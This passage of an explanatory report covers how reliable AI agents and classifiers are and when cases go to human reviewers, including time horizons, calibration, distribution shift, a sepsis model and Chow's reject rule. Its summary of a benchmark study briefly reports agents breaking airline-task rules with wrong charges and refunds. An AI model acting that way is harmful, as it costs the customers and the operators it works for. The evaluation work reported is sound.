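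A low ratio means success drops quickly at first and then more slowly. The real agent does worse on short tasks, and better on very long ones, than a constant-rate agent with the same 50% horizon. So the 50% horizon makes agents look more dependable on short, routine work than they are.

After seeing a reanalysis of METR's data, Ord has since dropped the constant failure rate and now thinks that the chance of failing per minute declines as a task goes on. The reanalysis used a more flexible curve, S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k), which matches his original model if k is 1 and has a declining failure rate if k is below 1. For AI agents, k came out at about 0.6, which puts the 80% horizon at 0.15 of the 50% horizon. That would be 44 minutes for Opus 4.5.

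Tasks of the same length may also differ in difficulty, a possibility Ord raised in 2025. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of its tasks and 30 minutes on the other half, and that its failure rate stays constant during each task. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 97 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.21, within the range in the table, even though the agent never becomes more dependable during a task.

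These explanations suggest different ways to supervise an agent. If the failure rate declines during each task, a reviewer should check the agent's work early in the task. If some tasks are much harder for the agent than others of the same length, identifying those tasks before the agent starts is more useful.

METR's results for GPT-5 show that differences between tasks explain at least part of the pattern. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, six attempts would all succeed on only one task in 64. But METR's scores don't show when an attempt went wrong, so the failure rate may also decline within tasks.

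People also fail more often at longer tasks. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, their success rate would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. People may be better than AI systems at noticing and repairing their own mistakes. Or the data may mix people of different abilities, which would flatten the curve in the same way as mixing easy and hard tasks.

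Anyone deciding whether to stop checking an agent's work would want to know its 99% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, but the evidence on this is very weak. For Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a declining failure rate (k = 0.6) implies about 15 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the declining-rate curve and predicts a 99% horizon roughly 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the declining-rate curve but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. An organisation that needs 99% reliability therefore has to measure reliability on its own tasks.

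### Other kinds of reliability

A success rate leaves out much that matters to an agent's supervisor, such as whether the agent would succeed again tomorrow and whether it can tell when it has failed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured these properties separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

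The researchers used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files or running code. The questions have three levels of difficulty, from one or two steps at level 1 to six or more at level 3. The researchers also used 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and tools, and made about 20% of tool calls fail. They used these runs to calculate twelve metrics, which the table groups into four kinds.

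| Kind of reliability | Metrics | Result on harder GAIA tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions and similar cost when the agent repeats a task | Outcomes became more consistent for some models and less for others; costs became less predictable for most |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept after tool faults, format changes and rewording | Little change for faults and formats; rewording was an exception |
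| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination (how well confidence separates successes from failures) and a score that combines them | Calibration and discrimination became modestly worse on average, with large differences between models |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, and severity of the violations | Main analysis was on τ-bench |

Accuracy fell for every model as the GAIA questions got harder, and the gap between strong and weak models widened at level 3. The consistency results are harder to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its share of successes. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds on all five attempts or fails on all five, and 0.04 if it succeeds on three. Some models were more consistent on harder questions, probably because they failed them every time. That makes their failures easier to anticipate but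 doesn't justify giving them more authority.

The robustness scores also need careful interpretation because each is a ratio of accuracy under changed conditions to accuracy under normal ones. If tool faults lower an agent's accuracy from 90% to 81% on easier tasks and from 30% to 27% on harder ones, it scores 0.9 on both. A stable score therefore means that faults reduce accuracy by the same proportion on harder tasks, even if the agent fails most of them. Most models scored close to the maximum for faults and format changes, so these tests may have been too easy to reveal a difference between difficulty levels. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes an agent meets in practice.

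Many Gemini and Claude models took far more actions on harder questions. This makes time and cost harder to predict, and anyone who reviews each step has more to read.

### Whether agents know when they have failed

Falling accuracy would be a smaller problem if agents could reliably tell their successes from their failures, because people could concentrate on the doubtful cases. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. They then paired every success with every failure and measured discrimination as the share of pairs in which the success had the higher rating. Ratings that carry no information would score 50%.

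Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated, and in some of the newest models it has become worse. An agent's average confidence can therefore be close to its overall success rate even if its confidence is no lower on the tasks it got wrong.

The researchers also checked whether accuracy rises when an agent sets aside the tasks it is least sure about. On GAIA, most models gained modestly. On τ-bench, most did no better than setting tasks aside at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gained even modestly. Discrimination on τ-bench therefore remains poor for most models, despite the improvement. With only 26 tasks, though, small differences between models on τ-bench may be noise.

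These results concern agents' reports about themselves, which Rabanser and colleagues chose because ordinary users of commercial models can obtain them without extra data or access to the model's internals. A separate model could instead judge the finished work, or a company could train a predictor on its own record of successes and failures. Because the self-reports were weak, large organisations have reason to try these alternatives, which may work better.

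The researchers found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Safety was partly an exception. The newest models broke τ-bench's rules much less often, and most violations were low or moderate in severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

### What human time leaves out

In the GPT-5 results, the time a task takes people only loosely predicts whether the agent succeeds, since it always passed some tasks and always failed others of similar length. This is partly because different tasks are hard for people and for AI systems. Ord notes that AI systems fail some simple problems of spatial reasoning and intuitive physics that people solve very quickly, but can quickly do rote mathematics that would take people an extremely long time.

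GAIA's designers chose questions of the first sort deliberately. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly, but they are difficult for AI systems because they combine several steps, tools and sources. A manager who used human difficulty to decide what to delegate would hand over many of these questions too early. (Unfamiliar inputs cause some failures on easy tasks too.)

Horizons also vary between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth in these areas but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A hospital therefore can't infer from a model's four-hour horizon in programming how long a task the model can handle in hospital work.

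A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. METR's professionals come to each task with little background, like a new hire, so they usually need longer than someone who already knows the project. Naam cites an estimate that the difference can be up to tenfold, so a four-hour METR task might take an insider only 24 minutes.

Naam argues that the gap is larger in practice. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's work, he calculates that AI models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's results are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. If background knowledge explained a tenfold difference, a gap of about three or four times would remain, which Naam attributes to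 the messiness of real work.

His comparison is suggestive, but he compares the company data with extrapolated horizons, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. METR's own findings agree in direction. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. Code that passes every test can still need a lot of work before a colleague would accept it.

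The November update includes tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America explains that developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but that training is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. This is a problem for human review because the work that most needs a person's judgment is also the hardest to score.

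### When reviewers disagree

AI agents can also appear unreliable because the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. With the faulty tasks removed, accuracy rose significantly for all the models, and calibration improved too. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if its correct answer is marked wrong.

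In content moderation, a post may have no correct label. For example, 60 out of 100 trained reviewers might remove a post that could be a threat or a joke between friends, while the other 40 would leave it up. Each might need only ten seconds to decide, so the post is easy if difficulty is measured by how long people take. But a machine that always gives the majority's answer would agree with a randomly chosen reviewer only 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen reviewers would agree with each other only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

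This kind of disagreement between reviewers limits how accurate any system can appear. Suppose reviewers split 98 to 2 on copies of a known video and 60 to 40 on insults between acquaintances. Measured against a single reviewer's labels, a system that always agreed with the majority would score 98% on the videos and 60% on the insults, and a better model could not improve either score. Reviewers probably split more often when a rule depends on what a speaker meant than when it depends on what an image shows, because they guess differently about the missing context.

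As with other ambiguous posts, more labelled examples would not raise the 60%, but a more precise rule might, and so might showing reviewers the rest of the conversation. If only one person reviews the post, the decision depends on who that person is. A platform can find out how common such posts are by having several reviewers judge the same sample independently before it measures the machine against any one of them.

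## Does reliability fall far from the training data?

Reliability can also fall because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases in a system's training data and the cases it handles in use. Content platforms face this constantly because people keep changing what they post and how they write. The drop in reliability is sometimes large and sometimes hardly noticeable, and confidence scores do not reliably indicate how large it will be.

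### New inputs, new frequencies and new meanings

Suppose a platform has trained a classifier, a model that sorts posts into permitted and forbidden, on last year's posts. People who write in a dialect that was rare in those posts then join the platform. Any speaker of the dialect could easily judge the new posts, but the classifier was trained on few examples of the vocabulary. Researchers call it *covariate shift* when the inputs change but the rules for judging them stay the same.

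Or scammers might target the platform, so that scams become ten times as common but still look like last year's.

If a harmless word becomes a slur, a post can match one in the training data word for word while the right decision about it is now the opposite. More training on the old labels would make the classifier worse.

These changes overlap in practice. Drug sellers may invent a code word, which is a new input, or give an ordinary word a new meaning.

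### What a change in frequency does

A change in how common violating posts are can make a classifier's flags much less trustworthy, even if the classifier works as before. Suppose it detects 90% of violating posts and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 posts.

| Share of posts that violate | Violations caught | Violations missed | Permitted posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
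|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |

The number of false alarms barely changes because nearly all posts are permitted in both cases. If p is the share of posts that violate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

A surge of scams that raises their share from 0.1% to 1% therefore makes flags more reliable, and the platform might reasonably let the machine remove more posts without review. If nobody changes the settings back when the surge ends, about 11 of every 12 removals will be wrong.

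Confidence scores become misleading in the same way. If the scores were well calibrated when 1% of posts violated the rules, a score of 0.95 meant odds of 19 to 1 that a post was a violation. When violations become ten times rarer, those odds fall about tenfold, to 1.9 to 1, or a probability of 65%. An operator who knows the new frequency can correct every score with this arithmetic, without retraining the model, but there is no correction this simple for new inputs or new meanings.

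### How far accuracy fell on real data

Much of the basic evidence on the other shifts dates from 2019 to 2021 and concerns models far smaller than today's. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which the data change in ways that happen in real use, such as a new hospital, a new country or a new group of users. They trained standard models on each and compared accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. Five of the results were:

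| Task | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy under shift | What the second figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | 92.2% | 56.0% | The worst-served group |
| Finding tumours in tissue images | 93.2% | 70.3% | A hospital outside the training data |
| Predicting the stars in product reviews | 71.9% | 53.8% | A reviewer near the bottom (10th percentile) |
| Classifying land use from satellites | 48.6% | 32.3% | Later years, worst region |
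| Completing computer code | 75.4% | 67.9% | Projects outside the training data |

The toxicity result is the closest to content moderation. The dataset has 448,000 comments on online articles, some of which mention one of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. Classifiers can learn to associate any mention of an identity with toxicity, and then flag harmless comments, such as one from a Christian who says he won't shop somewhere. The 92.2% is the average accuracy over all comments, and the 56.0% is the accuracy on the worst group, where a group is either the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention one identity. All eight identities appear in the training data, but some combinations of identity and toxicity are rare, and the average doesn't show how poorly the classifier does on them.

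Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed to cope with shifts. One, which gives extra weight to whichever group the model currently does worst on, raised the 56.0% to 70.0%. But on the other datasets the three methods generally did no better than ordinary training, and on the tumour images all three did worse.

A model can lose accuracy on unfamiliar cases simply because they are harder. One WILDS task is to find heads of wheat in photographs of fields, and the heads are harder to pick out in regions where wheat grows more densely. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity, Koh and colleagues compared a model trained only on photographs from the old regions with one trained on photographs from both the old and the new regions. They tested both on the same photographs from the new regions, where the first scored 49.6% and the second 63.3%. Since the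 test photographs were the same, the gap of about 14 points comes from the training data.

WILDS overstates how often accuracy falls when data differ from the training data. Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which accuracy fell sharply and left out others on which it didn't, such as recognising objects from a car in different places and judging the sentiment of reviews of different kinds of product. Nobody could have predicted from the descriptions alone that a new hospital would reduce a model's accuracy more than a new city.

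### Whether the better model stays better

An operator choosing between two models can easily test them on familiar data, and would like to know whether the more accurate one will also do better on unfamiliar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined this with more than 3,000 models, from simple older methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on new examples from its training source against its accuracy on examples from elsewhere.

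In most comparisons, plotting models' accuracy on unfamiliar data against their accuracy on familiar data gave points close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on a standard set of small photographs and tested on a later imitation of that set, and for 98.4% among models that classify satellite images. (The axes stretch both ends of the scale, so a rise from 98% to 99% covers about eleven times the distance of a rise from 50% to 51%.) The models were less accurate on the unfamiliar data, but the drop was predictable, and models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on unfamiliar data too.

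The tumour images were a serious exception. Models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they had trained on ranged from about 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue probably explain most of this. A hospital that bought one of these models because of its 95% accuracy could not have known from that figure how accurate the model would be on the hospital's own images.

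Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that models that do better on familiar data can even do worse on unfamiliar data if the training data are noisy and the inputs contain many irrelevant features. Moderation data plausibly fit this description, since reviewers disagree about the labels and posts are full of incidental detail. A platform therefore shouldn't assume that the model with the best test score will perform best on a new dialect.

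### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Hospitals ran into these problems with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model from Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays.

Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76% to 83% for its sepsis model. The AUC measures discrimination as the agent tests did. Here it is the share of pairs, each with one patient who has sepsis and one who doesn't, in which the model gives the patient with sepsis the higher score, and guessing would again get 50%. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the researchers measured 63%. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, but only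 12% of those patients had sepsis, and it still missed two-thirds of the cases.

Some of the fall from Epic's figure comes from a stricter test. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and ignored scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. This is more like a change in the meaning of "sepsis" than a change in the kind of patient, because the same patient could count as a case under one definition but not the other.

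The model's performance also varied with the patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the model with AUCs from 47% to 83%. A later comparison, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

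Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients' records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on about 227,000 patient visits at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. Its AUC was between 82% and 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the first version on the same patients, and it was better at every site. The versions differ in other ways too, so the local adjustment may not explain all of the improvement. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

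Even the improved model needs different settings at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases.

The frequency of sepsis also affected these results. The model wrongly flagged about 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with about 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. But a smaller share of MetroHealth's alerts were correct (20% versus 26%), because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. Wong and colleagues recommend that each institution test the model locally, which seems like the minimum precaution.

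### Language models and rare text

Koh and colleagues knew what was in their training data, so they could tell exactly which hospital or country was new. The developers of most large language models don't disclose their training data, so researchers have to estimate indirectly how far a task or text is from it. One proxy is how common the task or text is on the internet, where most of the data come from.

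In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is a probable sequence of words, even if probability is irrelevant to the task. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was probable and 13% when it was improbable. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

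The task itself can also be common or rare. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times more common online than ciphers that shift by 12, though the two are equally hard to decode. In one example with a shift of 12, the hidden sentence was about something that had not been planned from the beginning, but GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The output is good English, so the error is hard to spot without the answer.

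A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview of OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. The model did almost as well on rare versions of common tasks as on the common versions. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. But these tests may have been too easy to reveal a difference. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that begin with *i*, o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

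Improbable answers also still reduced o1's accuracy. On the letter-shifting task, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 at both ends, but its gap was larger, at 45 points compared with 38, partly because GPT-4 did so poorly at both ends that it had less room for a gap.

Both models are old, and time horizons have grown many times longer since. Current models would probably score well on all these tasks, so the tasks would have to be harder to be a useful test of how models handle rare text. The sorting result suggests that a model that gets both rare and common cases right on an easy test may still handle the rare ones less well.

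McCoy and colleagues also found that o1 generated more text when the answer was improbable, and on some rare tasks, even when accuracy was the same. A platform could send a post to a human reviewer when the model's reasoning is unusually long. It would first have to check whether long reasoning predicts errors on individual posts, since these results are medians for groups of examples.

### Altered versions of known problems

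Another substitute for measuring distance from the training data is to slightly change a problem that the model has probably seen. If accuracy falls although the new version is no harder, the model was relying on familiarity. In one example from McCoy and colleagues in 2023, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

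A platform can test a moderation model in the same way. The model's decision should stay the same when a threat is rewritten in another dialect, but reverse when changing one word turns the threat into a quotation in a news report. A model that only recognises familiar wording will tend to miss the threat in the first test and remove the report in the second. The platform needs both tests, because a model that removed everything would pass the first.

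Keeping the rewritten posts as hard to judge as the originals is difficult. If people also make more mistakes on the rewritten posts, unfamiliarity isn't the only possible explanation for the machine's mistakes. Having reviewers judge both versions without seeing the machine's answers would settle whether the two are equally hard.

### Languages with little data

The amount of text available in a language is a third substitute. A model trained mainly on English has had less chance to learn the insults, jokes and slang of a language with little text online. The platform probably also has fewer labelled posts in that language and fewer reviewers who can read it, so errors are more likely and harder to detect.

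A platform could easily overlook this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the classifier from the earlier example detects 90% of violations in its main language and wrongly flags 1% of permitted posts, while in a smaller language it detects 70% and wrongly flags 3%. If 1% of posts violate the rules in both languages, 48% of flags are right in the main language and only 19% in the smaller one. Speakers of the smaller language face three times as many missed violations and wrongful flags per post. But if they write only 2% of all posts, the classifier still detects 89.6% of violations overall and wrongly flags 1.04% of permitted posts, almost the same as in the main language alone.

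A separate threshold for the smaller language would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Reducing both requires a better model or more human review.

The gap is also hard to measure. The cheap method is to translate English test posts, which keeps the content the same. But translated posts contain few of the insults that native speakers use, so a model might pass this test and fail in use. Posts by native speakers are realistic, but they might be harder or easier to judge than the English ones, which is the problem Koh and colleagues had with wheat. The platform could adapt their solution by training a second model with many more labelled posts in the smaller language and testing both models on the same native posts. If the second model does much better, the gap is due to missing data and the platform can close it by paying for more labels.

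The gap in reliability between English and a language with less training text need not be proportional to the difference in the amount of text, because a language model may apply some of what it learned from English to other languages. This is more likely to help with a ban on selling weapons than with a ban on slurs, since slurs differ from language to language.

### Calibration under shift

A moderation gate will send more unfamiliar posts to people only if the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether this happens in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained models on images, text and ad-click records, then measured accuracy and calibration as the test data became less like the training data. For the main image tests, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths.

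To measure calibration, they grouped predictions by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A result of 10 points means confidence was off by ten percentage points on average. They compared several methods, three of which appear in the table. One uses an ordinary network's probabilities unchanged. *Temperature scaling* divides the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar data. An *ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks (ten here) that started training from different random settings.

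| Method | Small photographs: median gap | Small photographs: gap exceeded by a quarter of distortions | ImageNet photographs: median gap | ImageNet photographs: gap exceeded by a quarter of distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 points | 28.8 points | 10.2 points | 16.4 points |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 points | 18.0 points | 7.2 points | 12.9 points |
| Ensemble | 3.7 points | 11.0 points | 3.2 points | 5.3 points |

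Calibration worsened as the shift increased with every method tested, and good calibration on familiar data didn't guarantee good calibration elsewhere. Temperature scaling helped with mild distortions but much less with strong ones, and on the advertising data it made calibration slightly worse. This makes sense because temperature scaling uses a single number to correct the network's average overconfidence on familiar data, and unfamiliar data may need a different correction. Similarly, a platform that recalibrates its classifier on last month's posts can't assume that the scores are right for a dialect that first appeared this month.

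Ensembles did best overall. The networks in an ensemble tend to agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones, so averaging their predictions lowers confidence where it should be low. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but running them costs about five times as much as running one, which matters to a company that checks every post.

### Why a system can be confident and wrong

Most classifiers have no "none of these" output. Ovadia and colleagues trained models to recognise handwritten digits and then gave them images that weren't digits. Most of the methods they compared still produced confident predictions.

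The network's last step explains how this can happen. The network computes a raw score for each label, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A label with raw score s gets a probability of e^s divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the raw scores. Suppose that a clear handwritten 4 gets a raw score of 15 for "4" and 10 for each of the nine other digits. The probability of "4" is then 94%. Now suppose that a letter A, which vaguely resembles a 4, gets 6 for "4" and 1 for each other digit. The probability of "4" is again 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores and so discards the information that the A didn't resemble any digit very well.

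A moderation classifier with only two labels, "permitted" and "forbidden", has the same problem. It has to assign one of them even to a post in a language absent from its training data, and a single chance resemblance to a known insult may be enough to produce a high score for "forbidden".

Ovadia and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained models to tell ten kinds of bacteria apart by their DNA, then tested them on a mixture that included 60 other kinds. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right. A system allowed to act without human review at that level of confidence would have been wrong more than a third of the time.

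### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The simplest detector is the ordinary reject option, which escalates a case if the classifier's probabilities are spread over several labels. In another experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained a classifier on messages from ten online discussion groups. Most methods spread their probabilities more widely for sentences from an entirely different collection of text. But only ensembles did so consistently for messages from ten other discussion groups, which were much more like the training data. Slightly unfamiliar material is therefore harder to detect, and a platform probably gets more of it.

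A separate detector can examine the input instead, which could preserve information that softmax discards. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a filter of this kind that compares each case with the training set. Other designs train the classifier with an extra "none of the above" label, but some of these need examples of the unfamiliar material in advance, which are unavailable for slang that has not yet appeared. If any such detector escalates every post in a dialect, speakers of that dialect will wait longer for decisions, including on posts that the classifier would have judged correctly.

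A detector that looks at one post at a time can't detect a change in how often scams appear, because each scam in a surge looks normal. The platform has to look at totals. If the share of posts flagged is r, the formula from the earlier example can be rearranged to estimate the share that violate: p = (r − f) / (d − f). When the classifier flags 1.89% of posts, the estimate is 1%, the correct value.

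This works only while the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Suppose violations remain at 0.1% of posts, but an influx of posts in a new dialect doubles the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%. The classifier now flags 2.09% of posts, and the formula puts violations at 1.2%, twelve times the true figure. The platform might respond to this apparent surge by removing more posts automatically, which would be a serious mistake because few of the flagged posts are violations. A reviewer could tell a real surge from a false one in an afternoon by checking 100 flagged posts. About 53 would be violations if the surge were real, and about four if it were not.

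All these detectors miss a familiar word that has become a slur, because the post looks ordinary, the total number of flags doesn't change, and the classifier gives the post a confident score. Somebody who knows what the word now means has to read recent posts, including ones the classifier confidently left up. Reading them at random is slow. If the slur appears in one post in 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 posts has a 61% chance of not containing it. It is quicker to sample posts containing words that users have suddenly started to report.

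## The rule that decides which cases go to a person

After measuring how reliable its system is, an operator still has to choose the score at which a case goes to a person. The standard starting point is a rule from C. K. Chow, who began with character-recognition machines and in 1970 published a general analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. The rule compares the expected loss from letting the machine decide with the expected loss from asking a person.

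### Chow's rule

Suppose an error costs L, a review costs k, and reviewers are right with probability h. If the machine is right with probability p, letting it decide costs (1 − p)L on average. Sending the case to a person costs k for the review plus (1 − h)L for the reviewer's own mistakes. The machine should decide when

(1 − p)L < k + (1 − h)L

which rearranges to

p > h − k/L

With L = 20, k = 0.5 and h = 0.95, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.025 = 0.925. When the machine has a 90% chance of being right about a case, the expected loss is 2.0 if the machine decides and 1.5 if a person does, so the case goes to a person. At 95%, the expected loss from the machine's decision falls to 1.0, so the machine decides.

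Chow's version sets the cost of an error to 1 and uses a single cost, c, for rejecting a case. The machine rejects a case when its highest probability is 1 − c or less. In the example, c is 1.5/20, or 0.075, which gives the same threshold of 0.925. The cost can differ from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If a long video takes four times as much reviewing effort as a comment, so that k is 2, the video's threshold falls to 0.85.

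The threshold never exceeds h, the reviewers' accuracy, however harmful an error would be. If reviewers are right 95% of the time, a machine that is truly right 96% of the time should decide even the most serious cases, because a person would make more mistakes. Less reliable reviewers lower the threshold, to 0.825 at h = 0.85, because each review prevents fewer errors.

The rule uses the true probability p, but an operator needs to know only which side of the threshold p falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes. An operator doesn't have to know whether the machine is 96% or 99% likely to be right, because it would automate the case either way. Large errors in the estimates are still a problem. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities,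 which operators rarely have, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far off.

A platform can find its threshold by experiment. It has people check posts at several score levels and looks for the score at which the machine is right 92.5% of the time. If the model is overconfident, that score might be 0.97. A sample of 400 posts around one score measures the accuracy there to within about 2.6 percentage points, which is enough for most purposes. The platform has to repeat the test when the kinds of posts change, because calibration can get worse on unfamiliar cases.

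### When the two errors cost different amounts

For a moderation gate, let p now be the probability that a post breaks the rules, W the cost of a wrongful removal and M the cost of a missed violation. Removing the post costs (1 − p)W on average, and leaving it up costs pM. A review costs k + (1 − h)(pM + (1 − p)W), if reviewers are equally good at both kinds of post. Comparing these costs gives two thresholds:

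- remove the post if p > (hW − k) / (hW + (1 − h)M)
- leave it up if p < (k + (1 − h)W) / (hM + (1 − h)W)

The table keeps k = 0.5 and h = 0.95.

| Cost of a wrongful removal | Cost of a missed violation | Leave up below | Remove above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.261 | 0.961 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.039 | 0.739 |

A platform that starts to treat missed violations as less serious moves from the first row to the second. Its removal threshold barely changes, but its threshold for leaving posts up more than triples. This mostly affects low-scoring posts that used to go to a reviewer and now stay up without review. When Meta announced in 2025 that it would require more confidence before removing posts, it described only the change to the removal threshold.

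The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows W and M. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) makes the same criticism of cost-based rules in general. A platform can at least work backwards from the thresholds it already uses. Suppose its scores are well calibrated, its reviewers are right 95% of the time, and it removes posts automatically only when they score above 0.99. It is then acting as though a wrongful removal were at least five times as bad as a missed violation, and its managers can consider whether they agree.

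### Error against coverage

Suppose 1,000 posts fall into five bands according to the machine's chance of being right: 500 posts at 99%, 200 at 95%, and 100 each at 90%, 80% and 60%. The table shows what happens as the operator automates one band after another, using the values from the first example (L = 20, k = 0.5, h = 0.95).

| Bands the machine decides | Coverage | Error rate among its decisions | Total cost |
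|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 1,500 |
| 99% | 50% | 1.0% | 850 |
| 99% and 95% | 70% | 2.1% | 750 |
| 99% to 90% | 80% | 3.1% | 800 |
| 99% to 80% | 90% | 5.0% | 1,050 |
| All | 100% | 8.5% | 1,700 |

The second and third columns trace a curve of error against coverage, which El-Yaniv and Wiener analysed formally in 2010. If the confidence scores carried no information, the curve would be flat at 8.5%. If they ranked every correct decision above every wrong one, the error rate would stay at zero up to 91.5% coverage. The curve lets an operator compare two models without first deciding how serious an error is.

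The cheapest policy automates 70% of the posts, as Chow's rule implies, and it costs half as much as reviewing everything.

Such a curve is easy to misread because it shows averages. Suppose managers allow the machine an error rate of up to 5%, the same as the reviewers'. They would then automate 90% of the posts, including the band where the machine is wrong one time in five and each post costs 4.0 if automated but 1.5 if reviewed. The average stays within the limit only because the machine does so well on the easy posts. Limiting the average error therefore doesn't replace checking the cases nearest the threshold.

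### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods give a guarantee that holds even if the model's scores are badly calibrated. Instead of one label, the method gives each post a set of labels, and the set contains the right one at a rate the operator chooses, say 95%. It works as follows:

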